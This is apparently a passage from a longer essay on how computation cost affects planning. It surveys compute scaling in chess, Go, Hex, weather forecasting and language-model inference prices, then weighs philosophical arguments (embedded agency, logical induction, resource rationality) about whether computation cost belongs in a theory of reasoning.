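Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second on 480 specialised processors when it beat Garry Kasparov. In 2020 Michael Hippke estimated that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz home computer from 1994. He also found that old chess programs play much better on modern hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites both results.

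Hippke's first result suggests that a suitable program could have made Deep Blue's special hardware unnecessary. But nobody had that program in 1994, and faster hardware helped people find it. Developers of modern chess programs test changes by having versions play huge numbers of games against each other, which would have taken far too long on the machines of the time. Every comparison that runs a new program on an old computer has this problem, because it counts everything the developers learned by using new computers as an improvement in the program alone.

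### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson and colleagues also collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and measured how closely the two rose together. The table's last column gives the percentage of variation in performance that computing power statistically accounts for.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
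| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error lower by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Drilling for oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The protein figure comes from only five programs. The oil figure excludes the trend over time because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

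In each field, performance rose by the same amount each time computing power grew by the same factor. For chess, this agrees with the theory that multiplying a machine's speed by a given factor adds a fixed number of half-moves to the search. The Deep Blue team had predicted a similar pattern when planning its hardware, with a gain of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

Returns can diminish this quickly even without a search tree, as they do in weather forecasting. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid, and halving the spacing multiplies the work by about eight. The European forecasting centre reduced its spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule takes about 13,000 times as much computation. Because this growth is polynomial, faster machines can make the grid much finer, but the forecasts improve much more slowly. Between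 1972 and 2017, the average error of the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by a third of a degree, halving the remaining error would take about 30,000 times as much computing power.

The percentages in the last column are less reliable than the general pattern. If computing power accounted for 88% of the progress in chess, a modern program on a 1994 home computer should play far worse than Deep Blue, but Hippke estimated that it would play about as well. The 88% figure is probably too high because programs and machines improved over the same years, so comparing performance with computing power alone attributes the gains from both to computing power. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this, because they count the algorithm changes needed to use the extra computing power as part of its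 contribution.

They also cite experiments as evidence that computing power causes the improvement. Before buying a faster computer, for example, weather forecasters can run their current one for twice as long and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that more computing helps, but they can't show that it accounts for nearly all of the progress.

### Training more to search less

The records of the five fields mix many designs and years. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this by using a single algorithm, AlphaZero, and varying only the amount of computation and the size of the problem. AlphaZero trains a neural network by having it play against itself with the help of a tree search. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect their own two sides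 of the board.

Once a network had begun to improve on random play, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points, until it played perfectly. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. Jones points out that a player would have the same odds in a game where the highest random number wins and that player draws twice as many numbers as the opponent. He suggests that the programs may be choosing from pools of strategies whose size is proportional to their computation, but admits that the similarity could be a coincidence.

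Each additional row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a machine a thousand times faster could train a network to play perfectly on a board only three or four rows and columns larger in the same time. On a board of fixed size, faster hardware eventually removes the difficulty. Training a network to play almost perfectly on the 9 × 9 board took less than three hours on one graphics card.

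Jones also varied how much the program searched during play. Each tenfold increase in training let it play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. This surprised him, because he had thought of computation during play as much less demanding than computation during training. On reflection, he decided the key difference was that a search deals only with the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. The result supports the earlier argument for computing in advance, at least for a game that the program will play many times. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in which strength also grew with the logarithm of training computation.

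### The Bitter Lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, eventually do better than methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Adding such knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added knowledge makes it harder to take advantage of faster computers. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had repeatedly spent years on knowledge-based methods that general ones then outperformed.

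Jones's networks are a good example of Sutton's point. They started with only the rules of Hex, and their play improved steadily with more computation. Chess followed the pattern more slowly. Stockfish, for years one of the strongest chess programs, used evaluation rules written by people until 2020, when it added a small neural network and became considerably stronger.

The SAT and mixed-integer results do not contradict Sutton, even though better algorithms contributed about as much as better hardware. He was comparing general methods with specialised knowledge, not hardware with algorithms. Cutting planes and the clauses that SAT solvers add count as general methods because they work just as well for rosters or circuit designs as for delivery routes.

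Those results do count against a cruder version of the lesson, that researchers can rely on faster machines to improve their programs. Grasp was a general search method, and twenty years of faster machines let it solve just three more puzzles. The essay gives little help in choosing between Grasp and Glucose, since both are search methods without knowledge of a particular subject. The returns Thompson and colleagues measured also make Sutton's advice expensive to follow. If each further improvement of the same size takes ten times as much computation, progress depends on computation continuing to get cheaper.

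### Language models that reason before answering

Since 2024, language models have provided a new way to use computation to make a decision. Developers trained models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that on many tasks, their accuracy keeps improving as the user pays for more reasoning. Researchers call the computation used for this reasoning test-time computation, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

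Users pay for these models by the token, so the cost of an answer is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The price per token has fallen, but reasoning uses many more tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the combined effect by calculating what it cost to run whole benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, between April 2024 and November 2025. They looked mainly at models that were either better or cheaper than everything before them. For a fixed score, the price fell by these factors each year:

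- On graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), it fell by a factor of 5.3, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5.
- On competition mathematics (a mock version of the AIME exam), it fell by a factor of 11.7, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9.
- On repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), it fell by a factor of 4.7, but the interval from 0.7 to 32 is wide enough to include no fall at all.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best result costs ten times as much as before.

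The share of the improvement that came from higher spending varied by test. With cost held fixed, scores on the science questions rose only about half as fast as the record scores. In mathematics and software, record scores rose just 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost. On the mathematics problems, a model costing ten cents typically matched the score of a one-dollar model from three months earlier.

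### What the falling prices consist of

The price of an answer depends on the price of hardware, how much computation the program uses and how much profit the seller makes, so a fall in price does not show how much hardware has improved. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these three effects. They took the 30% yearly fall in hardware prices from other research. To estimate profit margins, they compared the whole market with open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep their margins low. They attributed the rest of the fall in price to algorithms. The yearly factors below follow from their figures.

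| Source of the fall in price | Science questions | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Lower margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

By this estimate, hardware contributed the least in mathematics, and only slightly more than margins did on the science questions. If only hardware had improved, the office robot could have planned one move further ahead about every four years for the same money.

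However, the separation is rough. The figure for algorithms includes everything that the other two figures leave unexplained, such as better training data, smaller models that imitate larger ones, and software that uses each chip more fully. Some companies may also sell open-weight models at a loss. The choice of models also makes a large difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, instead of only those that improved on their predecessors, the price of a given score on the science questions fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, and the interval around that estimate includes no fall.

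Estimates of how fast prices have fallen also vary widely between studies. *LLM inference price trends*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, including many more models, and leaving out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

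Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed the whole market instead of its cheapest offers and found that prices fell much more slowly. Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Gundlach and colleagues' factors of 5.3 and 11.7 correspond to falls of 81% and 91% a year.

All of the decline Zhu measured came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price. Prices for existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Half of the decline happened in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

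Zhu describes weaknesses in the estimate, which depends on a scale of capability built from benchmark scores. Six of the ten benchmarks that link the scale together showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated fall to about 29% a year, with an interval that includes no fall. Zhu also used list prices, so the estimate does not include any discounts.

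For planning, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them to do the same work. In a revision of November 2026, Zhu withdrew an earlier result about the price per task. The available token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and could not show whether that price had risen or fallen. Zhu also cites Luke Emberson and David Roodman's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023, but the data covered too few of the relevant models to test it.

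### Lower bills or harder problems

When computation gets cheaper, people can pay less for the same plans or spend the savings on better ones, and both have happened. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and has fallen since. Once programs could beat the world champion, owners had less reason to pay for more strength and began to prefer cheaper machines. In Go, where programs were still far behind the best players, hardware costs jumped in 2008, when MoGo's developers turned to supercomputers. They jumped again when AlphaGo, which used very roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

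Oil companies still use faster computers to take on harder problems. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, as the company looked for oil in places where it was harder to find. One successful well can be worth far more than the cost of the computation used to locate it.

So far, users of language models have behaved more like the Go programmers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, even though the price of reaching any given score fell, because people moved to larger models and longer reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at the most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

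In early 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagreed about whether such costs will last. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Ord thinks that training models by reinforcement learning is approaching its limits, so further progress will have to come mainly from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning gives a model more time to think but doesn't improve each step. It also costs money at every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Epoch AI accepts that these costs can be significant in the short run but doubts that they will persist, because the price of any given level of ability falls so quickly.

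Each side is right about a different kind of buyer. A buyer who needs a fixed level of ability can wait for the price to fall, as Epoch AI expects it to. One who always needs the best available model, perhaps because a competitor has it, faces a cost that Gundlach and colleagues found to be rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Ord's concern applies to the second buyer, and it would apply to everyone if prices stopped falling, as they did in Zhu's index in early 2026.

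Hardware accounts for little of the fall in prices that Epoch AI relies on. If prices kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a task that costs $3,000 today would cost $30 to $120 in two years. If only better hardware lowered prices, by 30% a year, the task would still cost about $1,500 in two years, and its price would take about 13 years to fall to $30.

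## Whether computation cost belongs to theory or to engineering

Engineers have made planning faster by building faster machines and writing better programs. A theorist can accept this and still deny that computation cost belongs in a theory of reasoning. There are two main arguments for this view. The contingency argument is based on the fact that computation costs change with the machine. The separability argument is that theorists should describe the ideal reasoner first and work out how to approximate it afterwards.

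### The contingency argument

Logic and probability theory stay the same when someone buys a new computer. The contingency argument holds every theory of reasoning to that standard:

1. A principled theory of reasoning does not depend on the device that does the reasoning.
2. The cost of a computation depends on the device.
3. A norm (a rule about how to reason) that mentions this cost is therefore engineering advice and not theory.

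"Depend" in step 1 can mean that the theory's advice changes or that the theory itself changes. Expected utility theory recommends an umbrella to someone who hates getting wet but perhaps not to someone who doesn't mind, and it is the same theory for both people because it takes their utilities as inputs. It could also take the cost of computation as an input. The norms in Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) stay true when the owner replaces the chip because they are conditional: if this is what it means for things to go well, and these are the limits on the agent, then this way of proceeding is the best it can do.

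Probabilities, like computation costs, depend on an agent's equipment. A robot with a better camera should be more confident about who is standing in the corridor, but Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, still belongs to theory rather than to camera engineering. This is a problem for a defender of the argument who replies that utilities belong to the agent, while a processor is just equipment.

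A better objection is that taking the machine as an input is not enough to make an account a theory. A printer manual also does this ("if the red light is on, add paper"), and it is not a theory. To count as theory, an account of computation cost needs results that hold for many machines.

Some results of this kind exist because step 2 is only partly true. Seconds, joules and dollars depend on the device, but the rate at which the number of operations grows with the size of the problem hardly does. Ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so work that takes T steps on one might take about T² on another. A method that takes n³ steps might then take about n⁶, which is much slower but still polynomial, while a method that takes 2^n steps remains exponential. The hardness results for planning therefore hold on every ordinary machine. Quantum computers may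 be an exception for a few problems.

The exact ranking of programs is less stable. In the example with three decision rules and an unknown deadline, doubling the machine's speed changed which program was best. The contingency argument is therefore right about norms that recommend a particular program for a particular task.

A theory of which action is best can leave out computation cost, but a theory of how to deliberate would have almost nothing to explain without it. An agent that could compute everything instantly would have no reason to compare routes in one order rather than another, or to stop comparing them. Icard quotes other philosophers who hold that deliberation would be a "waste of time" for an unbounded agent, or even unintelligible.

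### Agents inside the world they plan for

The contingency argument is less appealing if some limits would remain however much machines improve, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives reasons to think they would. The paper compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, sees only the screen, and can hold the whole game in his head. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, as every real robot and person is. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact, detailed model of it.

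The difficulty is clearest when the model has to include the agent. Suppose a robot with a terabyte of memory tries to keep a complete record of its building, including the contents of every memory chip. The robot's own memory is in the building, so recording its contents would take the full terabyte and leave no room for the rest of the building. Doubling the memory would not help, because the added terabyte would also have to be recorded.

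A compressed description of the world would take up less of an agent's memory. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of its world. It would then have the right model but could work out the consequences only very roughly, because it would be short of computation instead of memory.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call a related idea the big world hypothesis. In announcing a talk by Javed, the Alberta research institute Amii (2023) says that for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Javed recommends methods that need little computation and never stop learning. An agent that cannot store a good answer for every situation can still keep adjusting its answers to the situation it is in. The hypothesis does not apply to every problem,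 and finding a route among 50 locations is an exception.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, looked for a limit that applies to agents of any size. They model the agent as a small region of a much larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. An agent in a finite region has finitely many internal states, so it can't produce some behaviours. For example, a ten-bit device that gets the same input at every step can't print the digits of π indefinitely, because it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, and a faster clock only makes it reach that point sooner.

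They also proved that an agent of any size does worse if it stops learning, but only if it pursues a goal they defined, called interactivity. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent scores close to zero if it always does the same thing, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. An agent that repeats a random 1,000-bit pattern from its past scores about 1,000. Nobody can compute interactivity in general, so the theorem uses a substitute based on the agent's own prediction errors.

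In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, larger linear networks sustained higher interactivity, so extra capacity raised the limit without removing it. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary tasks require endless learning, because a robot that only has to deliver coffee in one building might do well with a fixed policy.

A different limit appears when the world contains other agents like the planner. Suppose two robots play rock-paper-scissors and each simulates the other's program to predict its move. Each simulation then contains a simulation of the simulator, and so on, so the computation never finishes, even on faster processors.

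Even AIXI's unlimited computation does not solve this problem. AIXI only considers environments that an ordinary program can simulate or approximate in a certain way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this excludes environments containing another AIXI, so the usual guarantees don't apply there. Demski and Garrabrant describe a partial solution called a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, and it answers at random wherever a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can reason about one another as equals, but they still need unlimited processing power.

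These limits come from size and self-reference more than from delay. They make it very unlikely that any machine could free every agent from every limit. But a fast enough machine can make the time needed for a particular task negligible.

### The separability argument

The separability argument holds that theorists should work out what a reasoner without limits would do, and engineers should then approximate it as closely as their machines allow. This does not require computation to stop taking time and resources. McCarthy's distinction between epistemological and heuristic adequacy is an early version of the argument.

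The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known version in a 1982 book on vision. He distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information: what it computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. For example, a cash register adds up prices because that is how shops work out what a customer owes. It can do this with decimal or binary digits, and with gears or transistors. Marr thought a procedure is easier to understand once one knows what it is for.

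Addition fits this scheme well because every correct procedure gives the same total. Planning procedures with a deadline often choose different actions, so computation cost affects what the agent does. A theorist can describe the task as "find the best route you can within two seconds", but that description includes computation cost, which this level was supposed to leave out.

The philosopher Julia Staffel has defended ideal norms for belief on the grounds that people benefit from getting closer to them, even if they never meet them. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. They would be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Together the bets lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.45 are closer to the ideal, in which the two add up to 1, and they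 reduce the sure loss to 10 cents.

How they get closer matters, however. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them more accurate, as measured by squared error, whether or not it rains. Changing them to 0.7 and 0.3 also makes them add up to 1, but if it stays dry, the total squared error rises from 0.74 to 0.98.

Computation cost can be left to engineers only if more computation brings an agent's behaviour steadily nearer to the ideal and each step nearer is an improvement. Faster hardware would then help wherever the agent started, but in fact it does not always help.

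### When more computation makes decisions worse

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found game trees in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves. A simple model, similar to the ones he studied, shows how. Every position offers two moves and is a certain win for one player. Neighbouring positions are won or lost independently, with the same proportion of wins at every depth. The program judges the positions at the end of its search and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. In the table, the program has to choose between a winning move and a losing one.

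| Half-moves searched | Chance of choosing the losing move |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 7 | 25% |

A deeper search relies on more evaluations, and one wrong evaluation can change how the program rates a move. A search that reached the end of the game would make no mistakes, but until it gets that far, the program plays worse as it searches deeper.

Chess programs play better with more computing power, so they do not show the pathology in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. Researchers traced the pathology mainly to the model's assumption that the values of neighbouring positions are independent. In chess, positions one move apart are usually about equally good. Evaluations may also be more reliable near the end of a game. In the model, when errors are rare, deeper search helps if the error rate of evaluations falls by more than about a fifth with each additional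 half-move. Whether more search helps therefore depends on the problem and on how accurately the program evaluates positions.

In a stranger example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. The agent takes the $10 when it has only a little time to search, but always takes the $5 when it has enough time.

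The agent takes the $5 because it can prove "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the agent takes the $5, any statement that begins "if I take the $10" is true. Finding a proof of the original statement makes the agent take the $5, which makes that statement true. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and a faster machine will find it sooner. The agent's design gives it no sound way to reason about actions it won't take, and more computation doesn't correct this.

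Economists call a more general version of this problem the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others may make matters worse. The same can happen to a planner. An ideal agent reconsiders its plan whenever it learns something new. Suppose the office robot gets a new camera image every second and takes ten seconds to plan. If it restarts planning with each image, it will never finish a plan or move, so it does better to ignore most of the images. A machine five times faster would still need two seconds to plan, so restarting with each image would still keep the robot from moving. With a machine twenty times faster, the robot could plan in half a second and reconsider after every image.

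A defender of the separability argument can reply that approximating an ideal agent means getting nearly as much expected utility, not copying its features one by one. In that sense, coming nearer to the ideal is always an improvement. But the designer then can't tell from the ideal which program comes nearest. To find out, the designer must compare the programs' expected utility on the machine that will run them, as bounded optimality requires.

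Russell and Subramanian suspected that AI research had started from the wrong place. They believed, though they called the belief unproven, that simple designs which eventually give the right answer may be poor starting points for finding the best program for a real machine. They also mentioned a proposal by Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman to restrict the environment until the ideal answer is quick to compute. The separability argument works on such tasks, but the agent can't handle harder ones.

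### What ideals are still good for

Judging an approximation requires a standard, which often comes from a theory that ignores computation cost. For example, showing that deeper search led to a worse move requires knowing which moves win. Similarly, psychologists need the correct answer to measure how far an estimate falls short of it.

Icard acknowledges the merit of this view. If one player can force a win in a game of chess, that player has a decisive reason to play the winning strategy, even though nobody can find it. "Sometimes it just takes a lot of time and effort" to work out what one ought to do.

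A standard for judging results differs from a model of an ideal reasoner. A chess move can be judged against the correct result of the game, however that result was found. Often even the correct result is unnecessary, as when developers test chess programs against each other without knowing the perfect move in most positions.

An ideal can also help people understand real agents. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer complaining that an abstract model needs too much computation for anyone to run. A theorist replies that the point is to understand something that will also matter for programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. They object to AIXI because it leaves out problems that every embedded agent has, such as representing a world too large to store, and a better approximation of AIXI would leave them out too.

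The best program for a real machine may teach people less than an ideal does. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". This gives theorists a good reason to study ideals, but it does not show that engineers should start their designs from ideals.

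### Knowing every consequence of one's beliefs

Standard probability theory assumes that a rational agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it, as it implies every mathematical truth. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

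Some philosophers accept this as a requirement of ideal rationality. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement. On his account, a statement is possible for a person as long as they don't know it to be false, and their probabilities have to respect an implication only once they know about it. Someone who has not computed the digit can then rationally assign a probability of 0.1 to it being a 7. A faster computer would change what this person knows, but it would not change Hacking's rule. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the laws of probability this way leaves open which probabilities to assign before the person has a proof.

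Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent cannot simply start with reasonable probabilities and correct them whenever it proves something new. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the agent starts without a single correct hypothesis. As it proves more theorems, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling down. Here, too, more computation does not bring the agent steadily nearer to the ideal. Garrabrant and colleagues report that one ideal, a scheme that Hutter and others proposed in 2013, has no computable approximation at all.

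Garrabrant and colleagues' solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 20% means a price of 20 cents. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time program can produce a trading strategy that earns unlimited profits at the reasoner's prices with limited risk.

Suppose a reasoner kept pricing the claim "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for ever more distant digits of π. A trader could sell a share in each claim for 20 cents and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, so if there is no quick way to predict the digits, a logical inductor must bring its prices down towards 10 cents.

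A principled theory can include a limit on computation. The definition of a logical inductor, for example, considers only trading programs that run in polynomial time. A program that does so on one ordinary computer does so on all of them, so faster hardware doesn't change what counts as a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues left practical running time to others. They proved that a program can meet their criterion, but they describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, it doesn't choose which questions to work on, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run.

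### Philosophical accounts that include the cost

Icard gives the value of a program π as

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U is how well the agent does at its task and C is the cost of the resources that the program uses. He interprets C as an opportunity cost. If someone could list every possible use of the agent's resources, a separate cost would be redundant, because the best overall plan would already account for it. But time and energy have far too many uses to list, so researchers measure how much of a resource a program uses and convert that amount into a cost.

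Like bounded optimality, this approach avoids the regress of deciding how to decide, because V is an outside assessment that the agent need not calculate or try to maximise. By that assessment, some agents would do better not to deliberate at all. But Icard cites work arguing that finding the best program is often as hard as solving the task itself, and that evolution would be no more able to find it than a designer. People may therefore have good mental habits without having the best ones.

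Thorstad holds that a sensible way of searching does not make the resulting choice rational. On this view, the two sides of the dispute would be addressing different questions. Norms for inquiry have to include the time and computation that thinking takes, but a theorist can still judge the resulting beliefs by norms that ignore both.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extended the approach to games. Each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the computation the program uses as well as on the outcome. Counting computation in the payoff can remove an equilibrium that would otherwise exist. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal chances for each move. Suppose that a win adds 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 point, and the computation for choosing at random subtracts 0.01 points more than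 the computation for always playing the same move. Against a random opponent, always playing rock does just as well and avoids the extra 0.01-point deduction, so the player switches to it. The opponent then switches to paper, the player to scissors, and so on, so no pair of programs is stable.

A machine a million times faster might cut the cost of randomness to a hundred-millionth of a point, but there would still be no equilibrium unless the cost were exactly zero. At that cost, two players who both choose at random could gain no more than a hundred-millionth of a point by switching, so they would probably not bother. A theory that ignores the cost is therefore wrong about whether an exact equilibrium exists, but nearly right about how such machines would play.

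### What the theory implies without cost figures

Suppose a theorist takes the view that costs are the engineers' business and refuses to put a number on them. Icard's formula still gives some answers. Take three programs that plan the office robot's deliveries:

| Program | Quality of its decisions | Operations per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 1 billion |
| B | 0.80 | 4 billion |
| C | 0.70 | 5 billion |

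The theorist can reject C at once, because B makes better decisions with fewer operations. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much quality to subtract for each billion operations. If the deduction is 0.1 units, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4. If it is 0.02, A is worth 0.58 and B is worth 0.72. B is the better choice whenever the deduction is below about 0.067.

The theorist can also predict how the choice will change if the price falls. Suppose an agent prefers program a at price p and program b at a lower price q, where n is the number of operations each program uses:

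U(a) − p·n(a) ≥ U(b) − p·n(b)

U(b) − q·n(b) ≥ U(a) − q·n(a)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

(p − q) × (n(b) − n(a)) ≥ 0

Since p is greater than q, b must use at least as many operations as a. Lowering the cost per operation therefore never leads the agent to choose a program that uses fewer operations. The earlier performance profiles followed the same pattern. The proof assumes that cost is proportional to the number of operations and that nothing else changes, so it doesn't cover a strict deadline or a rival who also gets a faster machine.

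The theorist can rule out fewer programs when several resources matter. If C needed only a tenth of B's memory, B would no longer be better in every respect, and the theorist could not reject C without knowing how to weigh memory against operations. If the engineers supply only a budget, such as a maximum number of operations, the theorist can rank every program within it by the quality of its decisions. Icard calls this the panoramic approach. For large problems, the theorist can also compare how fast the required computation grows, as in asymptotic bounded optimality.

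If researchers may choose a separate cost for every program, the theory can justify any behaviour. They could make C the best program, for example, by giving it a cost of zero and the other two a cost of 1. Icard prevents this by using the same factor to convert operations into cost for every program. If C uses five times as many operations as A, its cost must be five times A's, whatever the factor. Researchers often estimate the factor from people's behaviour, and once they have fixed it, the theory can fail a test.

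Including C(π) in the theory also makes no difference when computation takes so little time that C(π) is negligible for every program under consideration. The formula then reduces to U(π), as it does for a robot with 50 locations and a modern chip. When the remaining programs differ only by constant factors, as the mail sorter's sequences of networks did, the theorist cannot choose among them until an engineer has measured how long each one takes.
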